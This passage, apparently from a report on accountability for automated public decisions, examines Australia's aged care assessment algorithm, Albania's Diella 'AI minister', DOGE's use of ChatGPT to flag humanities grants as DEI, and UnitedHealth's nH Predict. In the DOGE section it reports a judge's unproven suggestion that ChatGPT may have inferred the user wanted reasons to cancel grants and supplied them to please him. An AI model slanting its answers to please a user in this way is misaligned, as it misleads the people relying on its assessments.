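One of the tool's designers, Lynda Henderson, has also turned against how the government uses it. Swerissen's article, also published in Aged Care Insite, mentions her "fury". When Henderson wrote about the tool in 2026, case managers responded that it had turned down clients with documented needs, and providers said that more than a third of applications for a higher level failed (HelloCare, 2026). Her objection carries weight because she has no reason to dislike assessment tools in general. The figure of a third is less informative,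 since some applications should fail under any system.

Formal reviews provide harder evidence. Aged Care Guide (2026) reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on. This is not an error rate for all decisions, because people who ask for a review probably have stronger cases than people who do not. Reviewers must presumably apply the same Rules too, so many of the changes may have come from correcting an answer rather than from doubt about the formula. Still, the high share suggests that a first result deserves less confidence than a binding rule implies.

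Rae, the minister, has not accepted that the tool has a fault. Asked in a March 2026 interview whether he planned to adjust the algorithm, he replied that it was "doing a good job". He pointed to changes that would speed up care for high-priority people and said that urgent cases still got approval within a month. The government has also funded 83,000 additional Support at Home places in 2025–26 and 32,000 in 2026–27, according to Aged Care Insite (2026). The extra places shorten the queue but don't help people who were assigned the wrong level of care.

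### Robodebt and the Ombudsman

In February 2026 Ryan asked Rae in parliament whether the reforms were just "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, also compared them to Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government introduced in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments.

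Robodebt's central error was averaging people's income. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme took a year's income from tax records and often spread it evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job and correctly claimed benefits. Averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while out of work, and therefore owed money. The government then left it to the person to prove otherwise. The averaging had no proper basis in law, and the government abandoned the scheme. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* places Robodebt in a series of Australian programmes that handed part of a difficult decision to a computer.

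In both Robodebt and aged care assessment, the affected person could not easily see how the government had reached its figure. But Robodebt's officials used a calculation that the law did not support, while the law requires aged care assessors to use theirs.

The Royal Commission on Robodebt, which reported in 2023, made two recommendations relevant to the aged care tool. It recommended that people subject to automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review and a plain-language explanation, and that the government publish the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended that a body be responsible for monitoring and auditing automated decisions.

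Officials in the health department had the first of these recommendations, Rec 17.1, in mind before the new system started. On 19 October 2025, one of them wrote to colleagues about it. The official thought that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", and noted that the Rules left out the regression equations. The department did not publish information about the algorithm until 6 October 2026. It therefore had no technical obstacle to explaining the formula, but it did not publish an adequate explanation during eleven months of live decisions.

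The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the inquiry and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. The Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results, and the Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also complied with neither of the two Robodebt recommendations.

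That phrase and the official's email can both be right, even though they seem to conflict. The equations are simple enough for an expert to check, but they are still a black box to anyone who is not allowed to see them. The Ombudsman welcomed the release of 6 October, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. Whether they can is a good test of whether the department has published enough, because a general description of the layers would not let them do so.

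In its defence, the department cited its 22,000 trials in 2023 and the later assessments. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This helps explain how senators could hear that the government never trialled the algorithm before the rollout, even though the department had cited thousands of trials. The trials tested the questions, and the government then attached a different algorithm and a different rule about who decides. Rintoul also reports, in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, that officials admitted they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm.

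The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or find out how often they were wrong. MND Australia had warned in April that an inquiry into complaints might not examine the algorithm itself, and in that respect it was right. The findings show that the department explained and supervised its system badly, but not that the system gives people too little care. They do make it harder for the department to show that the system gives people enough.

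### Attempts to restore human judgement

Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, introduced a bill that would let assessors vary a result when, in their clinical judgement, it was inaccurate. HelloCare (2026) reported in June that the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and let people assessed since November 2025 ask to be reassessed. The Senate passed the bill, but in the House of Representatives the governing Labor party moved to shut down debate.

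The Ombudsman similarly recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

Either reform would return real power to the assessors who meet applicants, but automation bias would probably keep many of them from using it much, and others may use it mainly for the applicants they like. The best evidence on both points would be records of how often, in which direction and for whom assessors changed a level while they still had the override. The government's case for removing the override would be weak if those changes mostly corrected obvious misjudgements, but fairly strong if they depended more on who the assessor was than on the applicant's needs.

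In 2026 the department made a smaller change that lets staff amend an assessment after seeing its result, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. The algorithm then calculates a new result. The department says this helps ensure that the assessment includes all the relevant information. This is useful when, for example, an assessor has left out a fall from last winter.

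But the change also lets an assessor who thinks level 3 is too low go back and describe the person as a little more dependent. The assessor would then be making a judgement about funding, while the file recorded only a change in the person's condition. An open override with a written reason would be more transparent, since it would at least show that somebody had disagreed with the algorithm. Delegates can see both the original and revised results, so the department can check how often the revised result is higher and which applicants have their assessments revised.

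The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. How much this helps will depend on what counts as exceptional, because a person placed just one level too low may not qualify. The government has also announced an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms, due for publication in the first half of 2027. That review could matter more than any override, because it could lead the government to change a bad weight in the algorithms for everyone.

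### Whether the government laundered its agency

Rubel and colleagues' definition has to apply to a particular party, and the natural candidate here is the government, meaning the minister and the department together. The government is responsible for deciding who gets publicly funded care at home. It gave the algorithm a decisive part in those decisions, and it describes the algorithm as consistent and fair. The remaining dispute is whether the government used those qualities to obscure its own part and therefore failed to account for what it did.

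The charge of laundering the decision to bind assessors to the algorithm is strongest for October 2025. The government had made this policy choice before the 2024–25 budget, but officials then prepared to present its effect to assessors as a clarification that followed from the law. An assessor who heard only this would have reason to blame the lawyers or the drafting of the Rules. The charge became much weaker in 2026. Officials told senators when the decision was made, the minister defended the tool in public, and the petition is addressed to him by name. People who are angry that no human can intervene now know to ask the minister.

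For decisions about an individual's level, by contrast, all five conditions appear to hold between November 2025 and October 2026. The department described funding as the result of clinical needs and a large body of data. It did not adequately explain how a person's answers produced a level, or how much of the result came from the experts who scored need and the officials who priced each level. The right to a review did not make up for this, because it is hard to challenge a calculation without knowing what went into it.

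The government could object that it hid nothing important, since two of the three layers were in the Rules, its budget was public, and few people want a regression equation in a letter about their care. It could add that no one has shown any intention to mislead. But the definition does not clearly require intention, and a letter could explain the result without an equation. The letter could tell the applicant which answers most affected the level, what would have led to a higher one, and that the government had set the value of each level with a limited budget in mind. The government has been better able to defend itself since 6 October, but it will answer the charge only if outside experts can reproduce a person's result and the person can get an explanation of it.

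## Albania's AI minister for public tenders

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to a chatbot called Diella and said it would rid public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, of corruption. Unlike the algorithm Australia's government defended, which already set people's level of care, Diella had not yet decided anything. Fourteen months later, the government was only about to start building the procurement system in which Diella would work, and prosecutors were investigating leaders of the agency behind Diella on suspicion of rigging tenders.

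### From chatbot to minister

Diella began on 19 January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. At first it answered questions and directed people to the right service. A few months later its developers added a voice and an animated figure of a woman in traditional dress. The Albanian Government's page on the minister lists 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital seal. But the e-Albania system produced those documents, so the second figure reflects the website's output more than the AI's.

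Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet on 11 September. He said it would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption*, but the government gave no details of human oversight. Brussels Signal (2025) reported a "step-by-step" process in which ministries would lose the power to choose winners. The German broadcaster DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) quotes his promise that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible, and every public fund 100% transparent".

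A week later, when parliament met to debate the new government's programme, Rama played a three-minute speech by the avatar on two large screens. Its script included the line "I have no personal ambition or interests". *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that opposition members banged on their tables until the speaker cut the debate short. The session lasted 25 minutes, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used the avatar to distract the opposition from the government's legitimacy and plans. The opposition helped him by protesting instead of debating, and did not explain how it thought the government would use Diella to hide corruption.

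### Why an impersonal minister was attractive

Albanians had good reason to doubt their human officials. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that when Rama made his announcement, a former president and the mayor of Tirana were in jail on corruption charges, and a former deputy prime minister had fled the country. Rama's own explanation was gentler. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which summarises a New York Times article, quotes him calling Albania "a country of cousins" where it is hard to be completely fair. Software does not have the family ties that an official awarding a contract may have to one of the companies.

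Albanians were comparing the machine with people they distrusted, as workers do when they expect bias from a human manager. Rama also had to convince outsiders, as Porter's army engineers did when they adopted fixed calculations. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission has repeatedly named corruption in procurement as an obstacle.

The argument for replacing officials is strongest for issuing documents. A clerk who controls a certificate can delay it until the applicant pays a bribe. If a website issues the certificate to everyone who qualifies, the applicant has nobody to bribe. Diella's defenders point to this benefit, which is real, although an ordinary online form can also provide it. The approach works only when it is clear who qualifies. In a tender, it is not clear who should win until people decide what to buy, who may bid and how much extra to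 pay for better quality.

### Who answers for Diella

In law, Prime Minister Edi Rama holds the decision-making power behind Diella, Albania's AI minister for public tenders. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* explains that the president's decree naming the 16 ministers does not mention Diella because an earlier decree appointing Rama had already dealt with it. Article 2 of that earlier decree made him responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". According to DW, the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The law firm Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* similarly notes that ministers must be adult, mentally competent citizens, and says that observers regard the appointment as symbolic.

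The decree therefore names someone to hold responsible, which Dora's care agency did not do. It does not specify what a company should do if it loses a contract because of Diella's error. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that Albanian law does not define how AI may operate or who is legally accountable for its actions.

The National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, developed Diella and manages the state's digital infrastructure, including e-Albania and public databases. It reports directly to Prime Minister Rama, according to Anliker, a journalist writing for the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung. Moving tenders from the ministries to Diella would therefore shift power from several ministers to an agency under the prime minister. Politicians would still be part of the process, but the public would see an avatar with no interests of its own.

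Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that AKSHI used technology from Microsoft and OpenAI to build Diella. OpenAI's language models generate the text, Microsoft supplies them through its cloud service, and AKSHI wrote the scripts that guide the replies. Tirana Times reports that the Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, has presented a version of Diella as part of its own work on digital government. As of October 2025, the government had published nothing about the training data, the code or human supervision, so outsiders could not tell which organisation had made which choices.

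The avatar's face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, an actor who had no part in those choices. In *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026), Bisha says she agreed in December 2024 to let e-Albania's assistant use them for one year, and that nobody told her it would become a minister. She is suing the government, AKSHI, Rama and the company that helped produce the avatar for €1 million in damages. The government says her claim has no basis. Strangers now call her "Minister Diella", and she worried about what the avatar would say in parliament.

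In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", an AI assistant for each member of parliament from his party. The assistants would transcribe sessions, brief members who had missed them and suggest responses during debates, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025). One of parliament's jobs is to hold the prime minister to account, so it matters who writes the assistants' instructions.

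### What Diella does in public tenders

Rama's description of Diella's job has become more modest. Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella* reports that he said at the launch of a platform for start-ups, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" Under the plan McCarthy Tétrault describes, Diella makes recommendations at four stages of a tender, and a human procurement expert reviews each one before it becomes official. All four stages affect who can win, though none of them is the choice of a winner. The last column gives invented examples of how a dishonest person could still influence the result.

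| Stage | Diella's planned task | How a person could still favour a company |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference | Help to draft what the government needs | Ask for a feature that only one company sells |
| Eligibility | Specify who may bid | Require experience that only one company has |
| Price limit | Help to set the maximum price | Supply an inflated earlier contract as the guide |
| Documents | Check that they are complete and valid | Put false information in a database that Diella consults |

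In each example, the software could work perfectly and accept no bribe. The reviewer might catch the problem, but might also have caused it.

This is also why Rama cannot fully keep both his promises. If a human has the final say, a company can still bribe that human. If nobody does, a company has more reason to bribe whoever writes Diella's instructions, and honest officials cannot correct Diella's mistakes.

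The system is not yet in place. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, published by the government's Media and Information Agency. In November 2026 Rama presented a reform under which a central body will buy on behalf of ministries. The agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* quotes him as saying that the government was ready to start work on a new electronic procurement system. Companies would no longer have to collect paperwork, because Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers. Developers were also preparing Diella to help with technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids, but humans would still make the decisions.

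24 Orë reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* that the avatar was already promoting the reform in a video message. So Diella's public role has grown much faster than its role in procurement. Koha reports that in December 2025, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial. That assessment is hard to reconcile with Rama's account eleven months later.

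Rama also argued in November that Albanian procurement was better than its reputation. He said the share of procedures in which officials negotiated directly with a company, without competition, had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year. In 2025, 23% of contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These figures are some evidence for his claim, but they don't measure whether competition was genuine. A rigged tender counts as competitive if its organisers arrange for a second company to submit a losing bid.

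### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 Albania's special court against corruption and organised crime put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest at the request of SPAK, a unit that prosecutes high-level corruption. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

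These are allegations. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and the owners of two technology companies, but had not indicted anybody. They arrested a businessman, Ergys Agasi, at the end of that month, and the investigation was still under way in October, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*

After Karçanaj's lawyers challenged her house arrest, the High Court replaced it with a ban on leaving the country and a duty to report to the police twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK*. The ruling concerned how to restrict her during the investigation and is not evidence for or against the charges. In the first weeks of the case, Rama said "we have to wait and see".

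Diella's development is not among the tenders that prosecutors allege were rigged, and none of the reported charges involve misuse of Diella. Pérez's headline nevertheless describes the AI minister as entangled in the scheme, which puts the software in place of the accused people. The case is still relevant to Diella because prosecutors suspect that the criteria in several large tenders favoured particular companies, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. If they are right, people at the agency behind the "incorruptible" minister were manipulating the kind of rule that Diella would help to write and apply. Even if all the accused are innocent, companies bidding for tenders will have a reason to bribe whoever controls those criteria.

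### Auditable work and a performance of accountability

The claim that others can audit Diella's work is a better argument for it than the claim that it cannot be corrupted. If Diella recommended letting five companies bid and an official cut the list to one, a good record would show who made the change and when. Officials who made the same decision in a private meeting might leave no trace. But the record would have to include the instructions and data people gave Diella, because someone could use those to get a first list with only one company on it. Someone who does not report to Rama would also need access to the record. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but by August 2026 it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

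Critics mainly complain that the government is making a show of accountability instead of providing it. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, borrows the phrase "avatar democracy" to describe this and repeats an observer's joke that the government can "blame the bot" for unpopular decisions. In September 2025, Tirana Times quoted a Facebook user who made a similar prediction: "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella."

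So far the blame has gone to people. Under Rubel and colleagues' definition, the government cannot have laundered its agency through Diella in awarding contracts, because Diella does not yet have a causal part in awarding them. But the government has already met another of their conditions by describing the system as impartial. The danger will come if a company loses a contract and officials reply that an incorruptible machine assessed the bids, without saying who wrote the criteria. Rama rejected that kind of answer at the United Nations in September 2026. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports him saying that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that behind every decision affecting the public there must be a human institution and a named person who can answer for it.

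The *New York Times*, as reported by Alfapress, also asks whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption. Dr Hoxhaj, whom the newspaper interviewed, replied that only time would tell, but that the government had not interfered in the AKSHI investigation and that the accused had been "exposed, and not hidden". This counts in the government's favour, though human prosecutors were the ones who exposed them. The alleged kidnapping also suggests how much a rival's appeals can threaten a rigged tender. A company may be less likely to appeal if it believes an incorruptible machine judged its bid.

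## ChatGPT and the cancelled US humanities grants

In early April 2025, staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office President Trump had created that January to cut federal spending, cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. They had used ChatGPT to help sort the grants for cancellation, and the acting head of the agency that had awarded the grants did not know they had used it.

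The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which Congress set up in 1965 to support work in history, literature, philosophy and related subjects. Outside experts, the agency's staff and a council of private citizens normally assess an application before the agency's chair decides. The agency rarely cancelled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could think of only "a couple" of cases in about twenty years, and in those he remembered, the recipient of the grant had broken its terms.

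Organisations of scholars and writers sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed what had happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

### From an executive order to a list

On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes and grants as far as the law allowed. DEI usually means efforts to include groups that institutions have tended to exclude, but The Preamble's *ChatGPT Killed $100 Million in Grants* points out that the president's orders hardly described it. Then, before DOGE arrived, the endowment's staff rated grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable, according to their connection with DEI and related subjects. Michael McDonald, the acting chair when the grants were cancelled, testified that the purpose was to identify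 grants for possible termination.

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from President Biden's term, with about $322 million still to pay out.

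Fox then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that the agency's staff had rated as not applicable. Nobody had told him to use a chatbot, according to Techdirt's *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive*. A list of the court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the organisations that sued, shows that Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions with the same prompt.

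The prompt began with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and included the instruction "Respond factually in less than 120 characters". The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No.", followed by "a brief explanation", and could not use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". ChatGPT received only the short description of each project in the agency's spreadsheet, not the application or the experts' reviews. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not read the applications either.

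Fox copied ChatGPT's answers word for word into his lists. One column recorded yes or no, and another, headed "DEI Rationale", held the explanation. He added the grants that the agency's own staff had flagged and, according to ACLS, marked all of those as DEI too. In total, 1,057 of the cancelled grants were marked as DEI.

### A film about the Colfax massacre

One grant would have paid for a documentary about the Colfax massacre. The description called the massacre "the single greatest incidence of anti-Black violence during Reconstruction", the period after the American Civil War. ChatGPT classified the project as DEI and gave this reason: "The documentary explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights." Fox kept the label, and DOGE cancelled the grant. McDonald later testified that he did not think the film involved DEI.

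Fox said under oath that he agreed with ChatGPT that the film was DEI. Asked why, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race." In this case, at least, ChatGPT's answer had not misled him, and he would probably have cancelled the film's grant if he had read the description himself.

### What the prompt decided

The president ordered agencies to identify organisations that had received money to provide or advance DEI. Fox used a much wider test, asking whether a project related to DEI "at all". A biography of a Black judge relates to diversity in some sense, but it is not a diversity programme. The words "at all" set a threshold, like the cut-off in the care agency's scoring system, and Fox chose the lowest one possible.

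The DOGE staffer did not define DEI in the prompt and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The Independent's *DOGE staffer who flagged grants to reject for 'DEI'* (2026) reports that he also struggled to define it. The results therefore depended on ChatGPT's interpretation of the term, and its answers were sometimes very strange.

| Project | Part of ChatGPT's reason for calling it DEI |
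|---|---|
| An edition of surviving laws from ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the area's "historic architecture and culture" |
| Digital copies of old Boston Pops concerts | It involves "sharing valuable cultural heritage" |
| A history of plastics and city building codes | The industry "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics" |
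| A museum of decorative metalwork | It promotes "understanding and inclusivity in the field" |

The agency's staff could rate a connection as low, but ChatGPT had to answer yes or no, so it could not say that a connection was weak or that the description was too short to tell. It also had to give its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the verdict unless the model worked through the question before replying.

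The ban on "this description" made answers about a few lines of text read like findings about a project. Fox may only have wanted tidier sentences, and ChatGPT still used the forbidden phrases at least twice.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated questions that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please the user. This is possible but unproven, and some of the answers were no. For example, ChatGPT answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but no for a programme in which veterans in West Texas would read war literature. Its stated reason for the no was that the programme "focuses on veterans". Someone could test her suggestion by submitting the same descriptions with a more neutral question and counting how many answers change.

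The two veterans' projects are better evidence of possible racial discrimination. Both served or honoured people who had fought for the United States, and the clearest difference between them was that one concerned an ethnic minority. Fox testified that he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's classification of projects as DEI would not discriminate by race.

The prompt also left out everything Congress had asked the agency to consider. The law directs the endowment to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture, and to pay particular regard to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. The prompt turned some features Congress favoured into reasons for cancellation. Fox did not ask in it whether a project was good scholarship or a waste of money.

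### Who approved the list

McDonald saw the list before DOGE acted on it and objected to part of it. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that DOGE should let a project continue if its "DEI Rationale" made clear it had no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" the recommendation.

The day before, Fox had told McDonald that he was "getting pressure from the top" and asked if McDonald was "no longer interested". The claim of pressure was a tactic to hurry McDonald along, and Cavanaugh admitted under oath that the White House had not put any such pressure on them.

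DOGE staff wrote the cancellation notices, and Fox sent them from an email address outside the agency. Each ended with McDonald's name typed as a signature. McDonald had allowed DOGE staff to use his name, but he testified that he had not typed it. In one version of the notice, they told recipients that the agency was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda" and did not mention DEI, DOGE or ChatGPT. Some agency officials were more candid. Christopher Thornton, the director of its research programmes, wrote that DOGE had terminated the fellowships he oversaw and that "this was not an agency decision".

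McDonald nevertheless testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon did not believe him, partly because he could not explain why the list kept some grants and cancelled others. She describes him as powerless, which may understate his responsibility. According to The Preamble, he said the president had instructed the agency to cooperate with DOGE, and that he supported DOGE's goal of bringing the agency into line with the president's order. He may not have been able to stop the cancellations, but he could have refused to put his name to them, which would have given recipients a better chance of finding out who had made the decision.

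### The government's defence and the rulings

McMahon first ruled on the case in July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Blocked From Canceling Grants at Humanities Endowment* (2025) reports that she granted a temporary injunction to the Authors Guild, which represents writers, but refused a similar request from ACLS. At that stage she had seen nothing about ChatGPT and little about DOGE's part in the cancellations. She thought the plaintiffs' claim that the government had punished them for their views was likely to succeed, but they had not yet shown the same for their claim that DOGE had exceeded its powers.

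On 7 May 2026, with much more evidence, she ruled for the plaintiffs on both points. Congress had given the power to fund projects to the endowment's chair, and no law let DOGE choose which grants to end. The cancellations also violated freedom of speech, because DOGE had chosen grants to cancel because of views it associated with DEI and their connection with the Biden administration. They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection too, since DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel.

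The government argued that voters had chosen a new administration, which was entitled to set its own priorities, reward merit and cut waste. It also relied on earlier cases in which the Supreme Court let the government decline to pay for certain kinds of speech. McMahon accepted that a new administration can change what it funds in future, within the law. But in the earlier cases Congress had imposed the limits, whereas here DOGE had invented its own and applied them to grants that people had already received. She also found no evidence that anyone had compared the merit of different projects.

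She also read the government as arguing that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. The passage she quotes from its brief is milder, saying that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of the descriptions and "inform DEI rationale". Her answer to both versions was that the classifications were the government's own, because DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question and adopted the answers. Fox had called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer.

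McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices and tell every affected recipient about her ruling. She did not order it to pay the grants immediately, so although the recipients won the argument about who had the power to decide, they might need to bring a separate case in another court to claim the money. This matters to people like Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor who says the terms of her $60,000 grant required her to take a year's leave from her job.

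### Whether ChatGPT disguised the decision

There is a good case that ChatGPT only saved time. Trump had announced the policy, and Fox testified that the executive order "was the lens" for the review, according to The Advocate. In May 2025 DOGE publicly claimed that the cancellations had saved $163 million and said that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". The government told the court that it did not dispute having cancelled grants because of their perceived relation to DEI. This openness makes it unlikely that DOGE was trying to hide its motives.

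ChatGPT's answers may not have changed many outcomes. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. If 1,057 of the cancelled grants carried the DEI label, about 420 were cancelled without it, so a "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. A "Yes" may often have given DOGE a reason for a cancellation it would have made anyway.

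But the public announcement did not explain how DOGE would choose which grants to cancel. Nobody could have learned from the president's order that an edition of Roman laws counted as DEI, or that two people with no experience of the humanities would judge it on a few lines of text. Fortune (2026) reports that DOGE also cancelled a $350,000 grant for heating and air conditioning. A scholar who lost a grant could reasonably ask why the policy applied to that project, but the notice did not include a reason.

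Within the government, ChatGPT's explanations made the list look more carefully prepared than it was. In his email, McDonald treated the "DEI Rationale" column as an assessment he could argue with, although nobody at DOGE had assessed the projects in any depth. He testified that he did not think AI was suitable for this job, so he might have objected more strongly if he had known that ChatGPT had written the explanations.

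ChatGPT did little to hide the administration's hostility to DEI, but it helped hide from McDonald how little work had gone into the individual decisions. For the recipients, McDonald's signature was the more effective disguise. McMahon calls it a "fig leaf" that made DOGE's decision look like one by the official legally in charge. Under Rubel and colleagues' definition, DOGE could not have laundered its agency through ChatGPT in the notices, because it did not tell recipients about ChatGPT, let alone present it as neutral or reliable. The government came closer to doing so in court, if it really meant to blame the chatbot.

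### How the lawsuit uncovered the process

The government at first gave the court 27 documents, all from the endowment, and wrongly presented them as the complete record. None showed who had selected the grants or by what criteria, and none mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that she could not review a decision without the material the decision-makers had considered. She ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to seek more evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and in January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath.

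The documents and the testimony were much more useful together than alone. Fox's spreadsheet preserved the descriptions and ChatGPT's answers, so the lawyers could show Fox the reason for a particular cancellation and ask whether he agreed with it. He did, but the spreadsheet alone could not have shown this, or that McDonald had never heard about ChatGPT's role. Without the documents, the witnesses could have described a more careful process, and McDonald's claim to have made the final decision, which his own email contradicted, would have been harder to challenge.

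This kind of exposure depends partly on luck. If Fox had typed his questions into a chat window and kept no copy, the lawyers would have had much less to ask him about. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald also used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and the plaintiffs complained that the government had failed to preserve some of their messages. McMahon criticised the government's record-keeping but imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case.

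It also took 13 months from the cancellations to the ruling, even though the plaintiffs included organisations with thousands of members.

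## An insurer's prediction of how long patients need care

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer. They say the company let a computer forecast called nH Predict determine when to stop paying for the patients' nursing care. The company says that its doctors made every decision to refuse payment and that the forecast only helps people plan. The lawsuit over the humanities grants established who had cancelled them, but nearly three years after the patients sued, the two sides were still disputing who had made the decisions.

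The patients had Medicare Advantage, a private version of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Traditional Medicare pays hospitals and nursing homes for the care they provide. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays an insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more if its members use less care. An insurer can save a lot when a patient leaving hospital goes home instead of to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the average cost to traditional Medicare in 2022 at about $14,650 for a stay in such a facility and about $1,907 for 30 days of home visits.

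### What nH Predict forecasts

The company naviHealth runs nH Predict and manages post-hospital care for several insurers. It began working for UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, in July 2019, and another UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. The tool compares a new patient with similar past patients. Its database covers about six million people, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a critical account of the company.

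UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed with sworn statements from the company's managers, gives the fullest official description of the tool. The tool estimates how many days a patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility, how much therapy they will have there and how much ability they may regain. It also estimates their risk of returning to hospital and the help they will need afterwards. In one 2019 case, it forecast a stay of 16.6 days.

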